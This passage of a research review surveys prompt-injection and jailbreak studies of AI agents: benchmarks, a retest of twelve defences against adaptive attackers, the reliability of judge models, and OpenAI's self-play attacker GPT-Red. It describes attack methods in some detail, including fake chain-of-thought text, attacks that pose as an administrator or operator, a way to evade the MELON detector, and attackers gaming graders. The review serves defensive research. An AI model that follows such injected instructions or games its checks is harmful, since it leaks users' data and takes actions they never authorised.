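| *WASP*, intermediate | The agent turns from the user's task to the injected instruction |
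| *WASP*, end to end | The agent completes the attacker's goal |
| *RedTeamCUA*, attempt | A judge model finds that the agent pursued the attacker's goal |
| *RedTeamCUA*, success | A program confirms that the harm occurred |

Evtimov and colleagues found that injected text often diverted the agents, but that the agents could seldom finish the attacker's task. Liao and colleagues measured the same gap between diversion and completion on 864 test cases, each starting on the page with the injected text. They ran each case three times and counted an attack as successful if any run succeeded.

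| Agent | Attempted the attacker's goal | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with computer-use tools | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator, if the user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, if the user stops flagged actions | 14.1% | 7.6% |

On the forum, GPT-4o tried to leak the user's files in 88% of the relevant cases but never succeeded. Leaking a file takes several steps, while deleting one can take a single command. Operator's low rates depend heavily on its user, because it asks for confirmation before important actions and warns about suspected injections. The last row gives its rates if the user always responds by stopping the attack.

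Liao and colleagues then ran 50 cases from start to finish, so agents had to find the page themselves. They chose these cases because attacks on them had worked especially often, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary use. The table shows the results for four Claude models.

| Model | Didn't reach the page | Ignored or detected the injection | Tried but couldn't finish | Completed the attack |
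|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 15 | 3 | 7 | 25 of 50 |
| Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 24 of 50 |
| Opus 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 38 of 46 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 of 50 |

Attacks succeeded 50% of the time against both Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6, but the rest failed for different reasons. Sonnet 3.7 mostly got lost or failed partway through the attacker's task, while every attack that failed against Opus 4.6 did so because the model recognised the injection. Opus 4.5, which came between them, was capable enough to finish the attacker's tasks but not much better than Sonnet 3.7 at noticing them, and attacks on it succeeded 83% of the time. A low rate of completed attacks is therefore weak evidence of security unless the model also rarely attempts the attacker's task.

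### Browser and computer-use agents in 2026

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. When agents operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the rate was zero after 200 attempts even without safeguards, so a model's result on one kind of task is a poor guide to its result on another.

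Vulnerability also seems to have varied greatly between scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 25 attempts would break about 99% of scenarios.

Later models did much better. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's largest agent safety gains over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection, including in browser and computer use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in the card's 129 browser scenarios. This is strong evidence of improvement, but the result is also compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2% on similar scenarios. In a broader injection test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

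OpenAI's figures also show a small remaining risk. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the company's October result for injections in outside material, which was not specific to browsers. The model failed about one test in 35. Its score for direct attacks was 99.99%.

The strength of the attacker matters as much as the number of scenarios. Anthropic has tested its Chrome extension against an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work, which is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. Outside researchers may still find new ones. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, June 2026) describes how the security company LayerX bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet. A demonstration like this proves that a weakness exists but doesn't provide an attack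 success rate to compare with those in the system cards.

Some developers add a separate model to detect injected text. *WAInjectBench*, a test of such detectors on web agents, found that they caught explicit instructions well but often missed subtle ones. For *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on about 177,000 examples. They report that it catches nearly all attacks on unfamiliar benchmarks, with few false alarms, and remains effective against adaptive attacks.

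Attacks can also take longer to work than most tests last. A document that an agent reads today could plant a false entry in the agent's long-term memory and change what the agent does weeks later. Chu surveyed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that carry over from one session to another.

### Robots

A robot that plans with a vision-language model can read signs and labels through its camera, so a printed sign could work like a comment on a web page, as text from a stranger that the robot may need to read without obeying. Zhang and colleagues expect robots to share the weakness they found in computer agents, because training data may lack many of the distractions in the physical world, but they tested no robots. Readable signs would probably be easier to use than altered pixels, because a camera's angle, distance and lighting keep changing. Even on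 screens, Aichberger and colleagues' patches failed on new layouts until the researchers optimised them over many layouts. An attacker might overcome the changes in camera view by optimising a printed pattern over many views, but would probably still need access to the robot's model or a close copy.

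## Twelve language-model defences retested against adaptive attackers

Developers have proposed many ways to protect chatbots and agents from jailbreaks and prompt injection, and they often report that attacks on the protected system almost never succeed. Nasr and colleagues, a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve of these defences in a 2026 USENIX Security paper. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

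The original tests mostly reused static attack sets, or ran a general method such as GCG with little computation and no changes to suit the defence. Image research had already shown that such tests can be very misleading, and Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are tested less well now than image-classifier defences were a decade ago.

### How the defences work

Three of the defences change only the text that the model receives. Spotlighting marks where each piece of text came from, so that the model can tell the user's request from outside material. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, in case the model has lost track of it. RPO defends against jailbreaks by adding a piece of text to the prompt. Its developers used a gradient search to find text that makes the model refuse a collection of known attacks.

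Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign all rely on training the model on attacks prepared in advance. Circuit Breakers trains the model to produce incoherent text when it processes harmful content. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate parts of the prompt and trains the model to ignore any instructions in the data. Meta SecAlign is a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, trained on pairs of better and worse responses so that it resists prompt injections.

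Another four defences are filters that check text before or after the main model processes it. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a proprietary filter from Google. When a filter flags text, the system withholds it or returns a standard refusal.

The last two defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and the incoming text, with instructions to repeat the key and ignore the text. If the detector doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a neutral request to summarise the tool outputs. If a tool call appears in both runs, it probably didn't come from the user's request, so MELON treats it as a sign of injection.

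### What the benchmarks measure

Most retests of prompt injection defences used AgentDojo. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates email, messaging, travel and banking systems, with 97 tasks that a user might request. Each test case combines one of these tasks with an attacker's goal in the same system, which gave 629 cases in the first version. In a banking case, for example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account.

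A program compares the simulated system before and after the run to check whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a judge model because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. They reported how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack with no harmful side effects, and how often the attacker's goal succeeds. They warned that it is easy to build a defence against any one attack, and intended others to add adaptive attacks. But many developers tested their defences only on the fixed attacks supplied with AgentDojo.

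The jailbreak benchmarks measure whether a model gives harmful answers:

- *HarmBench* (2024) provides a common set of harmful requests and a common scoring method, and its first run compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. As *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) explains, the requests cover several subjects, and some include a realistic personal or fictional context. A trained classifier decides whether an answer is harmful.
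- *JailbreakBench* (2024) archives the attack texts themselves so that others can reproduce a result. Its leaderboard accepts adaptive attacks and scores all entries with the same metrics.
- StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, asks for specific harmful information and scores how useful the answer would be. The researchers found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable, so an answer may comply and still be useless.

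### Four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as versions of one loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score each candidate by running it against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the search using what the scores revealed, then start again.

The researchers used the gradient attacker, GCG, only on RPO. They found gradient methods unreliable for text and generally recommend the other three attackers.

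The reinforcement learning attacker is a language model without safety training. It writes a candidate attack, receives the defended system's response and a score, and tries again. Each session has five rounds, and each test case has 32 sessions. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made almost no progress at first, then found a few attacks that partly worked and refined them quickly.

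The search attacker keeps its weights fixed and evolves a pool of attack texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes new variants based on earlier attempts, and a critic model describes how each one did and scores it from 1 to 10. Without these partial scores, all failed attacks would look the same, and the search would be close to guessing. The pool keeps the best attack in each of many categories of length and diversity, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early. The attacker can query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

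The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each submission, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

### Original and adaptive success rates

The fixed AgentDojo attack succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching in as few as 1% of scenarios, while the search attack succeeded in more than 95%. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attack, but the search attack reached 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on every HarmBench request tested against Circuit Breakers and on 98% against RPO, compared with 96% for GCG against RPO. It also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and Data Sentinel.

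Some of the defences can be added to any model, and the researchers tested these on several models. The next table shows the results for two of those models. An attack's success rate here is the share of scenarios in which it reached the attacker's goal.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed without attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
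| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The lowest static figures depend heavily on the underlying model. Spotlighting's 1% was measured on Meta SecAlign, which had already been trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success only from 30% to 28%. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded even without a defence, so any defence would have looked perfect in this test. PIGuard and MELON did stop the fixed attack on Gemini, and their rows are the clearest examples of defences that work against old attacks but not new ones.

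The fixed attack also gets one try per scenario, while the search gets up to 800. The increase from 0% to 71% for PIGuard therefore reflects both better attacks and more attempts, and the table can't show how much each contributed.

The successful attacks used familiar ideas. Some presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. Prompt Sandwiching does little against this, because reminding the agent of the user's task also reminds it of the supposed prerequisite. Other attacks imitated messages from the system's operator and often fooled the models trained on earlier attacks. Attacks on the filters tended to look like routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many genuine notes.

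MELON was the clearest case where keeping a defence secret gave little protection. On Llama 3.3 70B, search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defence, because it found attacks that happened to work only in the normal run. An attacker that knew exactly how MELON worked raised the success rate to 95% by instructing the agent to behave differently if it was only summarising.

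Nasr and colleagues compare the three trained defences' failure to that of image classifiers trained on fixed or weak attacks. Their results don't cover self-play, in which the attacker keeps learning during the defender's training. The study also left out designs such as CaMeL that plan the agent's actions before it reads outside text. These designs would block the attack by construction in most of the chosen scenarios, but they suit fewer tasks.

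### People against automated search

The human competition and the search attack overlapped on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while search succeeded in 69%.

This comparison favours the people, because it counts hundreds of competitors as a single attacker and gives the search only one run. Three competitors attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search's results also varied a lot between runs, so several runs would probably have broken more scenarios. The evidence supports using a varied crowd to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't show that a typical person finds them better than a machine does.

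Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies keep using human testers and tell them about every defence in the system. They advise academic researchers to spend time attacking their own defences by hand, and to release those defences in a form others can easily query.

### Large budgets and partial protection

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks more computation and feedback than most real attackers probably have, because they wanted to know whether each defence works rather than how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the system's design and has ample resources. A defence can legitimately rely on attacks needing an impractical amount of computation, as encryption does, but Nasr and colleagues don't think a day on a cluster of graphics processors is impractical.

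The paper's figures weaken the objection further. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took only 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. However, each query gave the attacker a lot of information that an outsider would seldom have, including the filter's confidence score.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker, which doesn't know which defence is present and learns only how many user requests its injection hijacked. Over six rounds, a language model suggests why earlier injections failed and writes a new one. On GPT-4o-mini, this raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28%, and against Protect AI from 7% to 15%. These rates are well below those in the earlier study, but the models and scenarios also differed, so the attacker's fewer attempts may not explain the whole gap.

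Ma and colleagues call the earlier study a valuable worst-case test but object that people often helped generate the attacks, which makes the study hard to reproduce or scale. This is a fair criticism of the competition, since nobody can rerun it with the same participants. The search ran without human guidance, but its code doesn't seem to be public, so other researchers would struggle to repeat it exactly.

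The twelve results also can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. Success against StruQ meant making the model print a chosen phrase, while success on AgentDojo meant making an agent take a harmful action. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and say they didn't intend to compare the defences. Breaking each defence on the kind of test its developers had used is enough to support their claim that each original evaluation was misleading.

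A defence that attackers can break may still make attacks harder. The strongest evidence is the competition's result for MELON. In one scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% succeeded with it. That difference could matter a great deal for a service that can block accounts after failed attacks. But Spotlighting showed no such benefit in its scenario on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 28.8% of submissions succeeded without it and 43.7% succeeded with it. Each comparison covers a single scenario, and the submissions with and without the defence may have come from different people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

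Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers and are useful as part of a larger defence. But Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary user tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Ma and colleagues likewise found that PIGuard and Protect AI cut the completion of ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model.

### When a model judges the result

The jailbreak results depend on who or what decides whether an answer is harmful. Judge models make mistakes, and Rando and colleagues point out that people without expertise can also struggle to tell whether a set of dangerous instructions would work.

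*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels for answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. On unmodified requests, for example, the HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45% of answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

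To save labelling effort, the researchers kept only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This made the sample unusually difficult by removing most of the plain refusals. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to the flagged answers, and the judges would do better on everything a model writes, but those answers determine a reported success rate. The human labelling rules favoured the attacker by counting an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't have worked, so an unusually strict definition of harm doesn't explain the false alarms.

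False alarms matter most when an attack makes many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and an attacker sends 100 versions of a request. If the errors are independent, the judge will report at least one success for 63% of requests, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, repeated sampling had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

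Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because they often agreed on the wrong answer. Keeping only the 41 kinds of request that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, but also narrowed what the test covered. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request before counting it as broken.

Judges of agents make similar errors. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts with those of AgentDojo's checking programs. The judge caught every successful attack, but only 52% of the attacks it labelled successful on a small Qwen model had reached their goal, and 29% on GPT-5. Part of this gap arose because the judge scored the apparent intention of the agent's first response, while the program checked whether the agent completed the attacker's task. Programs make mistakes too, and the organisers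 of the human competition had to let people overrule AgentDojo's automatic checks on appeal.

An attacker trained against a faulty score can also learn to exploit the score's flaws (proxy gaming). Against StruQ, the reinforcement learning attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which made the model likely to echo it. This produced a high score but little evidence about how well the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to exclude cases like this.

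### What a success rate means after 100 attempts

In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers behind the retest, said that a defence that works 70% of the time doesn't impress an attacker, who can try four times and will probably succeed at least once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

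The share of scenarios broken after repeated attempts depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose an attack succeeds in 2% of all attempts. If every scenario has the same independent 2% chance of breaking on each attempt, the share broken after 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If instead one scenario in fifty breaks every time and the other 49 are immune, the share stays at 2% however many attempts are made.

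More generally, if scenario i breaks with a fixed probability pᵢ on each attempt, the expected share of scenarios broken within k attempts is

S(k) = average over i of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

The average of the pᵢ gives S(1), but S(k) depends on how the pᵢ are spread out.

| How the 2% is distributed | Broken after 1 attempt | Broken after 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 2% chance | 2% | 87% |
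| Half have a 4% chance, half are immune | 2% | 49% |
| One in fifty always breaks, the rest are immune | 2% | 2% |

For a given average, S(k) is highest when the spread is even, so repetition alone can achieve at most 87% here. An attacker that learns from its failures can do better because its chance of success rises over successive attempts.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports tests of two versions of an attack on GPT-5. The researchers made four separate searches and tested each resulting injection six times. The two versions succeeded at nearly the same rate per test, 4.5% for the one tailored to a single task and 4.7% for the one meant to work across many tasks. But the general version succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs, compared with about 14% for the tailored version, because its successes were spread over more pairs.

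Two success rates are therefore comparable only if the attackers had the same number of attempts and both rates count the same thing, either attempts or scenarios. The attackers should also have similar feedback and knowledge of the defence, and success must be defined the same way. A curve showing how many scenarios are broken as the number of attempts increases is more informative than a single rate.

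A defence's measured strength also depends on how many of the benchmark's requests are open-ended. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user requests by how much they let outside material decide. Their attack on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard succeeded in 17% of cases when the request specified everything, and in 54% when the user left the choice of action open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

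### Multi-round tests in 2026

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li gave attacker models up to 15 rounds in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker could learn from the target's earlier responses, but the target treated each round as a new conversation, so earlier rounds could not weaken its resistance. Depending on the target, the success rate was between 0% and 1% counting only the first round, and between 8.3% and 19.0% counting all 15.

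Some of that increase would have happened without any learning. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 14% of the time. The first round may also understate what a single attempt can do, because an attacker with 14 rounds left might use the first to explore. A fairer test of learning would compare 15 adaptive rounds with 15 independent attempts by an attacker that sees no responses.

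Averages in the same benchmark can hide differences between models. Attacks had an overall success rate of 8.3% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, which the researchers treat as equivalent. Yet in one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. Model rankings changed so much between scenarios that a buyer would learn more from the scenario closest to the intended use than from the average. Results also depended on the attacker, since three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

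In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tested an attacker that works through 132 ways to phrase an injection, then rewrites the ones that fail. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a single fixed attack broke four of 97 AgentDojo scenarios, and up to 529 adaptive attempts per scenario broke only six. Haiku's weaknesses seem to be concentrated in a few scenarios, much as in the last row of the 2% example. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable to the fixed attack, even 100 independent attempts would have broken nearly all of them.

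The low total may partly reflect a weak attacker. Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open model, wrote the injections, and attackers tend to fail against more capable targets, as Panfilov and colleagues found for jailbreaks. When Qwen3.6-35B was itself the target, the fixed attack broke 10% of scenarios and the full search broke 43%.

Even the number of attempts is an imperfect basis for comparing attacks. On the Qwen model, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke 84% of scenarios with 41 attempts per scenario. Using the same total computation, the catalogue search made 529 attempts per scenario and broke about half as many scenarios. But the trained attacker's successes used only 21 of the catalogue's 34 broad techniques, while the catalogue search succeeded with 31. A model trained to resist only the trained attacker's successful attacks could remain vulnerable to the techniques missing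 from them.

Damianakis and Psounis also cite a test in which a general adaptive attacker broke 40% of scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 attempts. An attacker that could only forge conversation turns broke 64% of the same scenarios. The general attacker had underused this technique, so its 40% was only a lower bound on the model's vulnerability.

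## Training models against an automated attacker: GPT-Red

The trained defences in Nasr and colleagues' retest had learned from attacks prepared in advance. Years earlier, research on image classifiers had found that it works better to compute new attacks against the model while it trains. In July 2026, OpenAI described doing this on a very large scale. It trained a language model called GPT-Red to attack other models, then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

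### Earlier training methods

In 2024, HarmBench introduced R2D2, a method that attacks a chat model during its training. A full GCG search for every training example would take too much computation, so R2D2 keeps a pool of suffixes and improves some of them by a few GCG steps at a time against the current model. The model is then trained to refuse requests that carry those suffixes. Damianakis and Psounis cite the benchmark's finding that R2D2 protects least against attacks unlike the one used in training. Andriushchenko and colleagues later completely broke the model trained with R2D2.

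Latent adversarial training avoids searching over text. Activations are the numbers that a network's layers pass to one another. They vary continuously, so a developer can search for harmful changes to them by projected gradient descent, as if they were pixels. Training then aims for

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ]

Here h(x) is the activations that the early layers compute from the prompt x, g is the rest of the network, y is the answer the developer wants, and θ is the weights of both parts. The search is much faster than GCG. However, it can change the activations in ways that no text could produce, and a real attack might change them by more than ε. Resistance to these changes is therefore only indirect evidence of resistance to adversarial prompts.

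*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the instruction hierarchy, in which developers label each part of the input as coming from the system, the developer, the user or a tool, and train the model to follow the instruction with more authority when two conflict. A model can still misjudge where an instruction came from. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to attack GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with this training. The search hijacked the model in 37 of 40 test cases, which the researchers had chosen because they were known weak spots of another model.

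### The self-play loop

In self-play, an attacker and a defender train against each other. Wallace and colleagues built their training environments from ordinary tasks, such as searching the web, reading email or fixing code, and let the attacker alter a small part of what the defender reads. Each round has seven steps:

1. Pick a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender model to carry it out.
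2. Choose where the attack will go, such as a search result, and what it should achieve, such as sending a password to an outside server.
3. Let the attacker write a draft, run the defender on it, read what happened and revise. The attacker submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time, and the trial runs are thrown away.
4. Check that the final attack keeps to the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
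5. Put the attack in the chosen place and resume the defender's work from there.
6. Score the attacker on whether it reached its goal, and the defender on whether it resisted and finished the user's task.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

The rules in step 4 keep the threat model realistic. The attacker can change one tool's response or a few unprivileged files, but not the file that holds the user's standing instructions for the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message, which many real attackers would not, and often the defender's token probabilities. Programs and language models check each attack against these limits, because otherwise the attacker could score well by editing things no outsider can reach.

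Some proxy gaming by the attacker still got through. In one environment, the developer's rules forbade emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploited such ambiguities. A defender that trains on these cases may learn the grader's quirks as well as how to resist attacks.

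### Rewarding the defender for finishing the task

A defender rewarded only for resisting attacks could get a perfect score by giving up whenever a web page looked odd. He and colleagues give a simple form of the reward that avoids this:

r = U × (1 − A)

U is 1 if the defender completes the user's task, and A is 1 if the defender carries out the attacker's goal. Each is 0 otherwise. The defender earns the reward only when U is 1 and A is 0.

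This reward doesn't fully solve the problem. A model that ignores the injection but abandons the task scores zero, the same as one that obeys the attacker, so the score doesn't distinguish the two mistakes. When He and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward on two collections of attacks, the share of tasks it completed when not under attack fell from 40% to between 26% and 30%.

Their own method, PIPETTE, adds a score for each token the defender writes:

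log [ p(token | told to ignore the injection) / p(token | told to obey it) ]

During training, the developer knows where the injection is, so the same model can compute both probabilities. Tokens that fit the user's task score positive, and tokens that serve the attacker score negative. PIPETTE also rewards the defender for checking before each action whether it serves the user's request. With these additions and a different collection of attacks, the Llama model completed 41% of ordinary tasks, about the same as before any training.

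### Keeping both sides learning

The attacker learns by comparing several attacks on the same task and making the successful ones more likely. If they all fail or all succeed, the comparison teaches it nothing. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, calculate how often a group of K attacks is useful when each has a chance s of success:

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

With ten attacks per group, almost every group is useful if the success rate s is 50%, about one in ten is useful if s is 1%, and none is useful if s is zero. When Yin and colleagues trained a small attacker directly against GPT-5.6 Luna, it never improved because none of its attacks succeeded.

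Self-play makes this less likely because the defender gets stronger gradually. In controlled experiments by Wallace and colleagues, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist that strategy. Defenders trained this way became more robust than those trained against an attacker with fixed weights, even when the fixed attacker could test its drafts on the defender. Later versions of the attacker were also better against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker was not just replacing old strategies with new ones.

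When trained against a single defender, however, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses, which gave it an incentive to probe each one. In one run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. Varied attacks also matter for the next stage, because a production model can only learn to resist the kinds of attack it encounters in training.

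OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained it against earlier models up to and including GPT-5.5. The training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red because it would be useful to real attackers.

### GPT-Red against people and live systems

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in late 2025 to hijack agents by indirect prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis describe the version released to researchers, which has 41 scenarios involving tools, coding and computer use. To succeed, an attack often has to make the agent both carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user.

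OpenAI rebuilt the contest internally with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's summary post, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Some of GPT-Red's lead came from testing draft attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could query the target.

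Differences in method may explain why this result seems to reverse Nasr and colleagues' finding that people broke more scenarios than automated search. Nasr and colleagues pooled the results of hundreds of competitors, and their search used a model that had not been trained to attack other models. Wallace and colleagues also warn that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. A contest with scenarios fixed in advance gives people little chance to do so.

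GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it talks to customers and sets prices. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. In a separate test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They did equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

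### What GPT-5.6 learned to resist

An early version of GPT-Red discovered what Wallace and colleagues call fake chain-of-thought attacks, in which planted text imitates the model's own private reasoning. In one example, a user asks for a PDF agenda for a children's flag-football camp. A web page contains text that resembles the model's notes to itself, including a reminder that the agenda must tell parents to wire their fees to a certain account. GPT-5.1 treated the reminder as its own and put the account number in the agenda. GPT-5.6 recognised the text as an injection and ignored it.

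As a benchmark, OpenAI used a version of this attack called direct prompt injection, in which text from the user tries to override the developer's rules. The attack's success rate fell from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to under 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.1 already had instruction hierarchy training, so that training alone had given little protection against this attack. The fall can't all be credited to GPT-Red, because the models differ in many ways and OpenAI had used weaker precursors of GPT-Red on several versions in between.

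The tests of GPT-5.6 differ in how far they depart from its training:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, on Sol | 0.05% |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Under 4% |
| GPT-Red's strongest indirect attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | From 11% to just under 50% |
| Indirect injections that people wrote for the contest | 0% |

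OpenAI emphasises the 0.05% figure, one success in 2,000 attempts, but it comes from the attacker that supplied the training data. The third row shows a harder test. Wallace and colleagues sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks from training. GPT-5.6 resisted most of these attacks, so its training extended to new ones, but many still succeeded. Some of the failures may be grading errors, which the researchers say can prevent any model from getting a perfect score.

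The human-written attacks in the last row are the best evidence that resistance extends to attacks other than GPT-Red's, but they are a static set that their writers had no chance to adapt to GPT-5.6.

Indirect injections remain the bigger problem. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives their average success rates, which OpenAI added to its system card in August, as 3.77% on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. On Sol, indirect injections succeed about 75 times as often as direct attacks.

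It is also unclear how closely GPT-5.6's training followed the loop that produced GPT-Red. The post says that GPT-Red generated GPT-5.6's training attacks after its own training had ended. Neither the post nor the paper explains whether GPT-Red tested those attacks on GPT-5.6 during that model's training. If not, GPT-5.6 trained on a large and varied collection of attacks that weren't adapted to its progress.

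A model can look more robust because it is less capable or refuses more requests. OpenAI reports that its tests found general capabilities unaffected and that the robustness did not come from refusing legitimate requests. It gives no figures for either, so outsiders can't check how large a loss would have to be for the tests to detect it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on text injections. Robustness to attacks of those three kinds may therefore have improved less.

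### An attacker from outside OpenAI

Yin and colleagues addressed the problem of an attacker that never succeeds by training it against progressively harder targets. They trained a model with only 4 billion parameters against GPT-5 nano, an older and weaker target, until it sometimes succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna. They then trained it against Luna until it sometimes succeeded against Terra, and finally against Terra. The resulting attacker broke 45% of test cases on Terra within ten tries, compared with 1.6% when they skipped Luna.

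Their benchmark, AgentDyn, has 560 test cases in shopping, software and daily life. They trained only on the software cases and tested on all 560. These are the results for the attacker that had completed all three stages.

| Target | Trained against it? | Share of single attempts that succeeded | Cases broken within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 18.3% | 45.0% |
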